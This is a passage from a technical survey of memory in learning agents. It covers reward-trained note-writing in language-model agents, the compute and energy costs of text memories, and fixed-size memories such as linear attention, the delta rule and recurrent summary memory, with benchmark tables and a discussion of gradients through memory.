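In most systems of this kind, the language model writes notes, summaries or facts, and a program saves them in files or a database. When a new question arrives, the program or the model searches the saved text, and the best matches go into the prompt. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* collects 218 papers on memory in language-model agents from 2023 to 2025 and describes a shift from hand-written rules for managing memory towards rules that agents learn.

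Text has advantages over a matrix of numbers. People can read and correct it, it takes little space, and it remains available after an episode ends. A pretrained model can already read and write text, so the system can work without further training.

Memory kept as text has no direct gradient from use to storage, because each word of a note is a discrete choice, like the choice of a single memory row. In a fully differentiable memory, the gradient from a failed answer can be used to work out how each stored number should change. With text, the agent learns only that one note led to a better result than another, so it has to try several. Some attention-based agents, including HCAM and the gated transformer of 2019, also drop this gradient, but they do so to save storage and could restore it.

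### Training the writing with rewards

Reinforcement learning can still train an agent to write notes by treating writing as an action, as Peshkin and colleagues did with single bits in 1999. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) applies this to a language model with 4 billion weights. Its tasks are shopping over six sessions, repairing software, answering research questions and developing machine-learning models. The model can create, search and edit files throughout a task. When its context fills up, it writes a continuation file and starts again with an empty context.

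Training applies the policy-gradient rule to every word the model writes and limits the size of each change. A note that leads to a better result than expected becomes more probable, but every word in a response receives the same credit.

After 12,800 training episodes, the average success rate on 512 test tasks was as follows:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 17.4% |
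| Trained to use special memory tools | 25.3% |
| Trained to summarise its context | 48.0% |
| Trained to use files | 54.4% |
| The same, but with no training signal for memory actions | 21.1% |
| The same, but with only the continuation file | 41.8% |

The fall to 21.1% is strong evidence that the agent had to learn how to write its notes, since the rest of the training was unchanged. The notes also mattered during the task, since blanking the files when the context was first replaced lowered success by 14.1 percentage points. However, more than half of the improvement over the untrained model came from shopping, where summarising did equally well. The advantage of files came from the other three kinds of task.

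The special tools probably did badly because they were unfamiliar. Before training, the model assigned much higher probability to ordinary file commands than to equivalent calls to the tools, and even after training it almost never used the tools.

A single reward at the end of a task is a poor guide when an agent has written hundreds of notes. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, therefore reward each stretch of writing separately. They divide long conversations into chunks of about ten exchanges. Starting from identical copies of the memory, the model makes eight attempts at writing up to five chunks. Other models, whose weights stay fixed, then answer questions from each resulting memory and grade the answers. Each chunk gets a score:

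$$s = \text{recall} + 2 \times \text{later use} - 0.3 \times \text{growth}$$

The recall term measures whether the model can still retrieve the chunk's facts, and it includes trick questions about small talk that the model should not have saved. The later-use term credits the chunk for facts that helped answer questions spanning several chunks. The growth term penalises long notes. The training rule compares the eight scores for each chunk separately, so one attempt can be rewarded for its second chunk and penalised for its fourth.

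This solves the storage problem much as MERLIN did, by providing a training signal close to the moment of writing. As in MERLIN, the training signal also stops at a boundary. The best of the eight memories becomes the starting point for the next five chunks, and if it contains a mistake, no later result can correct the writing that caused it.

The trained model averaged 55.49% on tests with four memory systems, up from 47.66% for the model it started from. Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model, scored 54.62% as the writer. The smaller trained model led Claude by at most 0.02 points on two of the systems, effectively a tie, and by 2.86 points on a system it had not trained with. It had also learned from a stronger model before the reward training began, and Fei and colleagues did not test the parts of their method separately, so the chunk scores may account for only some of the gain.

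An agent can also leave its language model unchanged and train only the retrieval. In *MemRL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attach a value $Q$ to each stored experience. The agent first finds experiences similar to the current task, then ranks them by a mixture of similarity and value. After the task, it updates every experience it used by $Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. With $\alpha = 0.5$, two successes with $r = 1$ raise a value from 0 to 0.75.

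This method resembles neural episodic control, with text in place of vectors. Across four benchmarks, it raised the share of tasks solved at least once by an average of 3.8% over the best competing memory. But all the notes in a prompt share the same reward, so a useless note can gain value by appearing alongside a good one. The method also learns which notes to use, not how to write better ones.

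### What text memories cost to run

A system that answers quickly may have done a large amount of work beforehand. Omri and colleagues measured the total work for five histories of about 360,000 tokens each, with 60 questions per history. All the systems in the table used the same language model with 32 billion weights on a single processor.

| System | How it builds its memory | Correct answers | Total time | Model calls | Energy |
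|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Indexes the original text by keyword | 47.0% | 16 minutes | 300 | 0.16 kWh |
| GraphRAG | Extracts a network of people, things and relations | 46.0% | 1.8 hours | 3,215 | 0.58 kWh |
| Mem0 | Extracts facts and merges them with older ones | 32.0% | 4.0 hours | 4,538 | 1.4 kWh |
| Letta | Lets the model decide when to read and write | 27.7% | 14.4 hours | 18,394 | 4.3 kWh |

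Letta used 26 times as much energy as a keyword index and answered fewer questions correctly. Keyword search suits many of the questions because exact matches help answer them, and the accuracy gap narrowed or reversed on some harder types of task. None of these systems had learned from rewards what to write either, so the table shows how much energy writing uses without that training, not the best that text memories can do.

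Building a memory saves time only if the agent uses it often. Mem0 took about 48 minutes to build a memory from each history. Answering 76 questions with the full text in the prompt, at 38 seconds each, would take about as long. The comparison is rough because the two timings come from different models.

Storage is a smaller problem than computation. For a history of a million tokens, Mem0's files took about 12 MB, while the key-value cache in the earlier example would take 262 GB. In Letta and other systems where the model manages its own memory, adding a note involves searching and comparing the existing notes, so the number of tokens processed rises faster than the length of the history. None of the systems deletes old notes by default.

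## 2021–2026: memories of fixed size

Key-value caches and files of notes grow with an agent's history. A robot with little onboard memory, or a server running many agents at once, may need a memory that stays the same size however long the agent runs. Old and new items then have to share the same space, so the rule for writing matters much more than in a growing memory.

### Linear attention and the delta rule

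The simplest fixed-size memory comes from removing the softmax from attention. With $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the key and value of step $i$, and $q_t$ for the current query, the read becomes

$$m_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q_t$$

The sum in brackets does not contain the query, so the program can keep it as one $W \times W$ matrix $M_t$ and throw away the individual keys and values. Each step adds one term, $M_t = M_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$, where $v_t k_t^{\top}$ is an outer product, a table of every number in $v_t$ multiplied by every number in $k_t$. Practical versions of linear attention also transform the keys and queries to make all the weights positive, and divide by a running total. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) that, apart from that division, linear attention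 is the fast-weight memory Schmidhuber published in 1991.

Linear attention can only add, so when the value for a key changes, the old value stays in the matrix. Schlag and colleagues replaced the addition with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960. The network first reads what the matrix currently returns for the new key, $\bar v_t = M_{t-1} k_t$, and then writes only the difference:

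$$M_t = M_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\,k_t^{\top}$$

The network computes the write strength $\beta_t$, between 0 and 1, from the current input. If the key has length 1 and $\beta_t = 1$, the new value completely replaces the old one. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) points out that each update depends on what the matrix already holds, unlike in linear attention.

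Suppose the memory records how many objects are in each room of a house. Each value is one number and each key is a pair of numbers, so the matrix is a single row of two numbers. The kitchen has the key (1, 0), the hall (0, 1) and the attic (0.6, 0.8).

| Write | Matrix with plain addition | Matrix with the delta rule, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: 5 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| Hall: 3 | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
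| Kitchen: now 2 | (7, 3) | (2, 3) |
| Attic: 1 | (7.6, 3.8) | (0.44, 0.92) |

After the third write, plain addition returns 7 for the kitchen, the sum of the old and new counts. The delta rule returns the correct counts, 2 for the kitchen and 3 for the hall. The attic's key overlaps with both of the others, so the fourth write also changes the answers for the kitchen and hall. The delta rule then returns the correct 1 for the attic, but 0.44 for the kitchen and 0.92 for the hall. No matrix of this size could return all three counts, because correct answers for the kitchen and hall force the answer for the attic to be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. The delta rule resolves such conflicts in favour of the latest item. Plain addition gets all three wrong and returns 7.6 for the attic.

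The delta rule is closely related to the erase-then-add write of the neural Turing machine (NTM). If every key has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the delta rule does exactly what an NTM does when it puts a weight of $\beta_t$ on one row and sets its whole erase vector to 1. With $\beta_t = 0.9$, the kitchen's count would go from 5 to 2.3 under either rule. But an NTM write spread over several rows damages all of them, while the delta rule leaves alone anything stored under a key at right angles to the new one. The NTM, however, can erase some of the numbers in a row and keep the rest, which the delta rule cannot do with its single write strength.

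### Forgetting and strengthening

Many later designs also multiply the matrix by a factor between 0 and 1 before each write, so that old content fades. As in any recurrent network, steady fading would erase the memory of the corridor's sign long before step 1,000, so the network has to learn to keep the factor near 1 while the agent walks past blank walls. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) shows that a family of recent sequence models, including Mamba2, RetNet and mLSTM, a matrix version of the LSTM, can be written as fast-weight memories with different update rules.

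Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, give every entry of the matrix its own factor:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \odot G_t + \eta_t\, v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad G_t = 1 + \tanh\big(\theta_t\, c_t^{\top}\big)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is a write gate, and the network computes the vector $c_t$ from the current input. The factors in $G_t$ lie between 0 and 2, so the network can strengthen an entry as well as weaken it. The program draws $\theta_t$ at random from 128 trained vectors at every step, which makes the factors at different steps less alike. This is meant to stop the product of many factors from vanishing or exploding. Le and colleagues prove that the average product stays at 1 if the inputs average zero and the factors at different steps are independent.

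An average of 1 does not prevent a typical product from shrinking. If each factor is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the average product after 100 steps is still 1, but a typical product, with 50 of each, is about 0.0000006. Le and colleagues measured the products shrinking over 100 steps, although more slowly than in the other versions that learned their factors.

The agents nevertheless did well. Le and colleagues report that their agent perfectly solved a task like Hung and colleagues' colour matching, with 500 steps of apple collecting between the colour and the choice. No other memory exceeded 25%, including mLSTM and a fast-weight memory based on Schlag and colleagues' work. On four of the hardest POPGym games, each at three difficulty levels, their agent's average return was −5.1 on a scale from −100 to 100. A GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, scored −28.4, and the best earlier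 matrix memory scored −24.2. Two of the twelve settings account for about 70% of the lead over that earlier memory. At the hardest level of three of the games, all the agents did badly or the differences were small. Training took nine hours per task, compared with seven for the GRU.

State-space models keep a vector instead of a matrix and update it linearly, $z_t = A z_{t-1} + \phi(o_t)$, where $A$ is a matrix and $\phi$ a trained network applied to the observation. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why this can be enough for an agent in environments with little randomness, even though the correct way to update beliefs about a hidden state is nonlinear. If the hidden state changes in a fully predictable way, each observation adds a term to the logarithm of each state's probability,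 and a linear memory can compute that sum exactly. In the corridor, the two hypotheses are "prize on the left" and "prize on the right". The sign adds evidence for one, and blank walls add none.

They also proved that a linear memory can find the true state almost as often as possible when random jumps are rare. When jumps are frequent, the probability of a state becomes a sum over several possible pasts, and the logarithm of a sum is not linear. Their memories also need one number for every possible hidden state, which is infeasible in a camera-based environment. The proofs show that good linear memories exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them.

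### The delta rule in robots

The fast-weight memory that did poorly in Le and colleagues' tests had to learn from rewards. Robots trained on demonstrations get a correct action at every step, and with that stronger signal the delta rule has worked well. Zhao, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *DRAM*, added a gated delta-rule memory to robot policies that otherwise saw only the present. Each camera frame produces many keys and values, one pair for each patch of the image. Writing them one after another would make the result depend on an arbitrary order, so DRAM finds the matrix that best fits all of them together while staying close to the old one:

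$$M_t = \arg\min_M \; \tfrac12 \lVert M - \gamma_t M_{t-1}\rVert^2 + \tfrac12 \sum_i w_i \lVert M k_i - v_i \rVert^2$$

For a single patch, this reduces to the gated delta rule, with $\gamma_t$ as the factor for fading and $w_i$ setting the write strength.

On nine two-armed tasks that require memory, DRAM succeeded 57.8% of the time. The same underlying policy without memory scored 10.4% and the best earlier memory system scored 42.0%, although those figures come from a separate evaluation. In a more direct comparison, on a task with several stages, a real robot succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with DRAM and in none of 20 without it.

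The trained policy also came to depend on its memory. On a set of longer simulated tasks, it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 96% for the original policy. When the researchers cleared the matrix every 8, 32 or 128 frames, success fell to between 73% and 76%, which shows that a policy trained with memory does not necessarily return to its old behaviour when the memory is missing.

The delta rule is one step of gradient descent on the error $\tfrac12\lVert M k_t - v_t\rVert^2$. This suggests replacing the matrix $M$ with a small neural network that is trained while the agent runs. Titans (2025) applied this idea to language models, and RoboTTT (2026) applies it inside a robot's action network. Zhao and Jones's sparse memory belongs to the same line of work and also learns by gradient descent during use.

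### Memories carried between segments

A transformer can also have a fixed-size memory. The usual method cuts the episode into segments, lets the transformer attend freely within each one, and carries a few vectors over to the next. In the recurrent memory transformer of 2022, these vectors are memory tokens, which the network processes along with the input and rewrites in every segment. The memory is a recurrent state that changes once per segment, so a gradient passes through far fewer updates than in an LSTM.

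Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *ELMUR*, gave each transformer layer its own $N$ memory slots. The layer reads all its slots during a segment and rewrites one at the end. It fills empty slots first and then turns to the slot that has gone longest without an update. There it stores a mixture, with a share $\lambda$ of new content and $1 - \lambda$ of old. If the new content had nothing to do with the old, a stored item would lose half its strength after about

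$$N\, C\, \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-\lambda)}$$

steps, where $C$ is the length of a segment. For 8 slots, 10-step segments and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is about 530 steps.

ELMUR retained information for much longer in practice. Trained on demonstrations of the corridor task with three segments of 10 steps, it chose the correct arm every time in corridors of up to a million steps. The formula underestimates retention because the network computes a slot's new content partly from its old content, so it can copy information forward. The corridor task also makes copying easy, since the agent needs to keep only one bit and nothing else in the corridor is worth storing.

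ELMUR succeeded 89% of the time when a simulated robot had to recall which of three colours it had seen, but only 23% of the time when there were nine colours. On 48 POPGym tasks, its total score was 10.4, only slightly above the 9.0 of an LSTM trained on the same demonstrations. In further tests on the three-colour task, Cherepanov and colleagues found that success was near perfect when the memory had at least one slot per segment, so that nothing had to be overwritten, and dropped sharply when it had fewer.

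Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) let the memory grow slowly instead of fixing its size in *Memo*, which is unrelated to MEMO, the question-answering network of 2020. Memo summarises each block of 256 steps in 32 tokens and keeps all the summaries, so its memory grows at an eighth of the rate of a full cache. On the same kind of household search used to test ReLIC, the agent that attends to its full history, Memo's success rate was 7.5% higher than that of full attention.

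Gupta and colleagues also built a fixed-size version that passed on only the latest summary. It learned more slowly on a small grid task and had about 5% lower success in the household search. Doubling the summary to 64 tokens did not close the gap, and 128 tokens made training unstable. They attribute the difference to gradients. When the agent keeps every summary, the gradient from an error at a late step can reach an early summary without passing through all the rewrites in between.

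### Recurrent Summary Memory

In October 2026, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, came to a different conclusion about fixed-size summaries. Their agent, Recurrent Summary Memory (RSM), has two parts. A buffer holds up to 32 recent steps, which a small transformer can attend to individually. A summary of four tokens, each a vector of 256 numbers, holds everything earlier. When the buffer is full:

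1. Four trained queries attend to the old summary and the 32 steps in the buffer.
2. A trained matrix turns the results into four new tokens, which replace the old summary.
3. The program empties the buffer, so only the new summary carries anything forward.

The agent stores 249.9 kB, of which the summary takes up only 4.1 kB. Nearly all the rest is the buffer's keys and values in three layers. A full-history transformer of the same size adds about 6 kB per step and reaches 24.58 MB after 4,000 steps.

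Wang and colleagues trained agents with RSM and the other memories using AMAGO's learning algorithm for 8 million steps each, on tasks of at most 500 steps. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark 8-by-8 room for a hidden key and then a hidden door. In CountRecall, 104 cards appear one by one, and at each step the agent must say how many cards of a given category have appeared. In MazeRunner, it must reach three goals in an unfamiliar maze with scrambled controls. Agents with each type of memory solved the corridor task at length 128. For the long test, the researchers let the trained agents continue for 4,000 steps in the same room or maze.

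| Memory | Stored after 4,000 steps | Doors in 500 steps | CountRecall accuracy | Maze goals reached | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 steps | Maze goals, last 500 of 4,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSM | 249.9 kB | 29.1 | 0.989 | 80% | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| Full history | 24.58 MB | 27.4 | 0.998 | 74% | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| GRU | 3.1 kB | 29.6 | 0.930 | 64% | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Memo | 3.24 MB | 29.6 | 0.956 | 86% | 10.6 | 1.8 |
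| Last 40 steps only | 246.1 kB | 24.1 | Not tested | 75% | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| RSM without its summary | 249.9 kB | 2.0 | 0.680 | 74% | 2.9 | 19.2 |

At the training length, RSM performed about as well as the growing memories, and no rival was clearly better. Over eight times that length, RSM and the GRU maintained their performance while the growing memories got worse. In the maze, the full-history agent and Memo almost stopped reaching goals.

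The agents' behaviour depended on the summary. When Wang and colleagues replaced an agent's summary with one from a different room, the agent looked for the key where that room's key had been. The summary could also make doors harder to find. When the room changed every 500 steps without a memory reset, RSM found a door in 34% of the new rooms. An agent trained without a summary found one in 72%, presumably because it was not relying on outdated information. RSM still completed more doors per room, 9.4 against 1.9, because the other agent could not return to a door it had found.

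Overwriting the summary was safer than adding to it. A version that added the new tokens to the old ones matched RSM at the training length and in the long search for doors, but in the long maze test it fell to 5.0 goals, and its summary vectors grew to tens of times the size of RSM's. Clearing the memory after each attempt restored its performance to 21.2 goals, so the accumulated content must have caused the decline. An additive update gives gradients a direct path through time, much like the LSTM's fixed feedback weight, but it can hurt performance when an agent runs for longer than it trained.

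These tasks barely test how much a fixed summary can hold. The positions of a key and a door in an 8-by-8 room take only 12 bits to record, and a one-token summary did as well as summaries of 4, 8 or 16 tokens. Each result also comes from only three training runs. RSM was ahead of every alternative at the end of the long tests in all three runs, but it needed at least 4.4 million steps to learn the door task well, while the other successful memories needed at most 3.6 million. Gupta and colleagues also found that fixed-size summaries learn more slowly.

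### Why the growing memories declined

The long test does not prove that keeping more history is harmful in itself. The growing memories had to process histories far longer than any in training, while RSM never attends to more than 40 entries. Clearing Memo's memory after each attempt in the maze raised its final score from 1.8 to 22.2 goals, so its accumulated summaries caused the low score. The full-history agent scored only 0.7 with the same treatment, so its failure must have another cause. The maze test was also unusual for all the agents, because in training they had only one attempt at each maze.

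Training on longer histories can help. Gupta and colleagues found that Memo and a full-history agent, both trained on 4,096-step histories, improved until about 10,000 steps and then got worse. After further training on 16,384-step histories, both did better in the long test, and the full-history agent maintained its performance to at least twice the new training length. But another of their results supports Wang and colleagues. Memo did slightly better over 32,000 steps when it kept only its most recent summaries and steps, 1,024 entries in all, than when it kept everything, so summaries beyond a certain age were useless or harmful in that test.

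Accumulating summaries therefore seems to help while the agent learns, but to hurt once it runs far beyond its training length. This doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because Gupta and colleagues' fixed-size version also did worse than Memo in tests beyond the training length. Gupta and colleagues' agents used camera images and much longer segments, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt Memo to their smaller network. Either difference could matter.

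Evidence from agents trained on endless tasks also points towards recurrent memories. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) compared a GRU with Transformer-XL, which attends to a sliding window of stored past steps. On three tasks with a fixed end, the transformer completed 99% of the work on average when it also learned to reconstruct its observations, and the GRU completed 82%. On endless versions of the same tasks, the GRU did better every time. In one, it carried out over 100 commands and the transformer carried out 17. In another, it collected 23.9 coins and the transformer collected 6.7. These results, from five runs per task, show that a ranking from short tasks can reverse in long ones, but they aren't evidence against storing full histories, because the transformer's window had a fixed length.

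### What the gradient through memory is worth

Wang and colleagues also tested what happens when the gradient stops at every segment boundary. In this version of RSM, no later error can reach the step that writes the summary. The four queries and the matrix that produce the summary therefore get no training signal at all, although the rest of the transformer still learns from errors within each segment. On CountRecall the accuracy was:

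| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradients through every summary | 0.989 |
| Gradients cut at each boundary | 0.914 |
| No summary carried forward | 0.680 |

The version with the cut kept about three quarters of the summary's benefit. But the full gradient reduced the error rate from 8.6% to 1.1%, a large improvement for an agent that has to be reliable.

CountRecall is a fairly easy test of this approximation. The agent needs running counts to answer questions in the current segment, so its hidden states contain them whether or not a later error trains it to keep them there. The summary also has to preserve them through only three rewrites. In the corridor, by contrast, the agent has no use for the sign in the segment where it appears.

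ELMUR still solved the corridor task, although it also cuts the gradient between segments. According to its equations, later errors cannot train what a layer writes, so the network has to learn to read whatever is stored. This was enough in the corridor, where the sign was the only detail that mattered and the demonstrations supplied the correct turn, but it may not be enough for an agent that learns from occasional rewards and sees thousands of irrelevant details.

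Gupta and colleagues found that cutting the gradient did more harm in the household search. They took a transformer trained on short histories and taught it to summarise, with gradients reaching back either through all the summaries or only through those of the two preceding segments. The second version improved much less as it gained experience of a house. The two performed equally after 16,000 steps, but only because the first had deteriorated. Together, the three studies suggest that cutting the gradient does little harm when the network would represent the necessary information anyway, and more when it has to learn to pick that information out of a stream of images.

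Training without cutting off gradients takes a lot of storage, because a memory of fixed size does not keep training storage constant. RSM's training replays whole tasks and sends gradients through every summary, so its storage grows with the length of the task. DRAM's training storage grows with the length of its gradient window. *DeltaNet-PC* (2026) reports the same growth for linear attention and the ordinary delta rule, which store on the order of $TW$ numbers per layer during training and $W^2$ during use. Its own method avoids backpropagation through time and stores only on the order of $W^2$ numbers per layer during both training and use.

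Farr and colleagues also train agents without storing the past, by carrying exact gradients forward through simple recurrent units. Each of their two algorithms beat a memoryless network on four of five POPGym tasks, but each also failed to learn at least one task that the other learned. Small recurrent agents can therefore train with constant storage, but not yet dependably.
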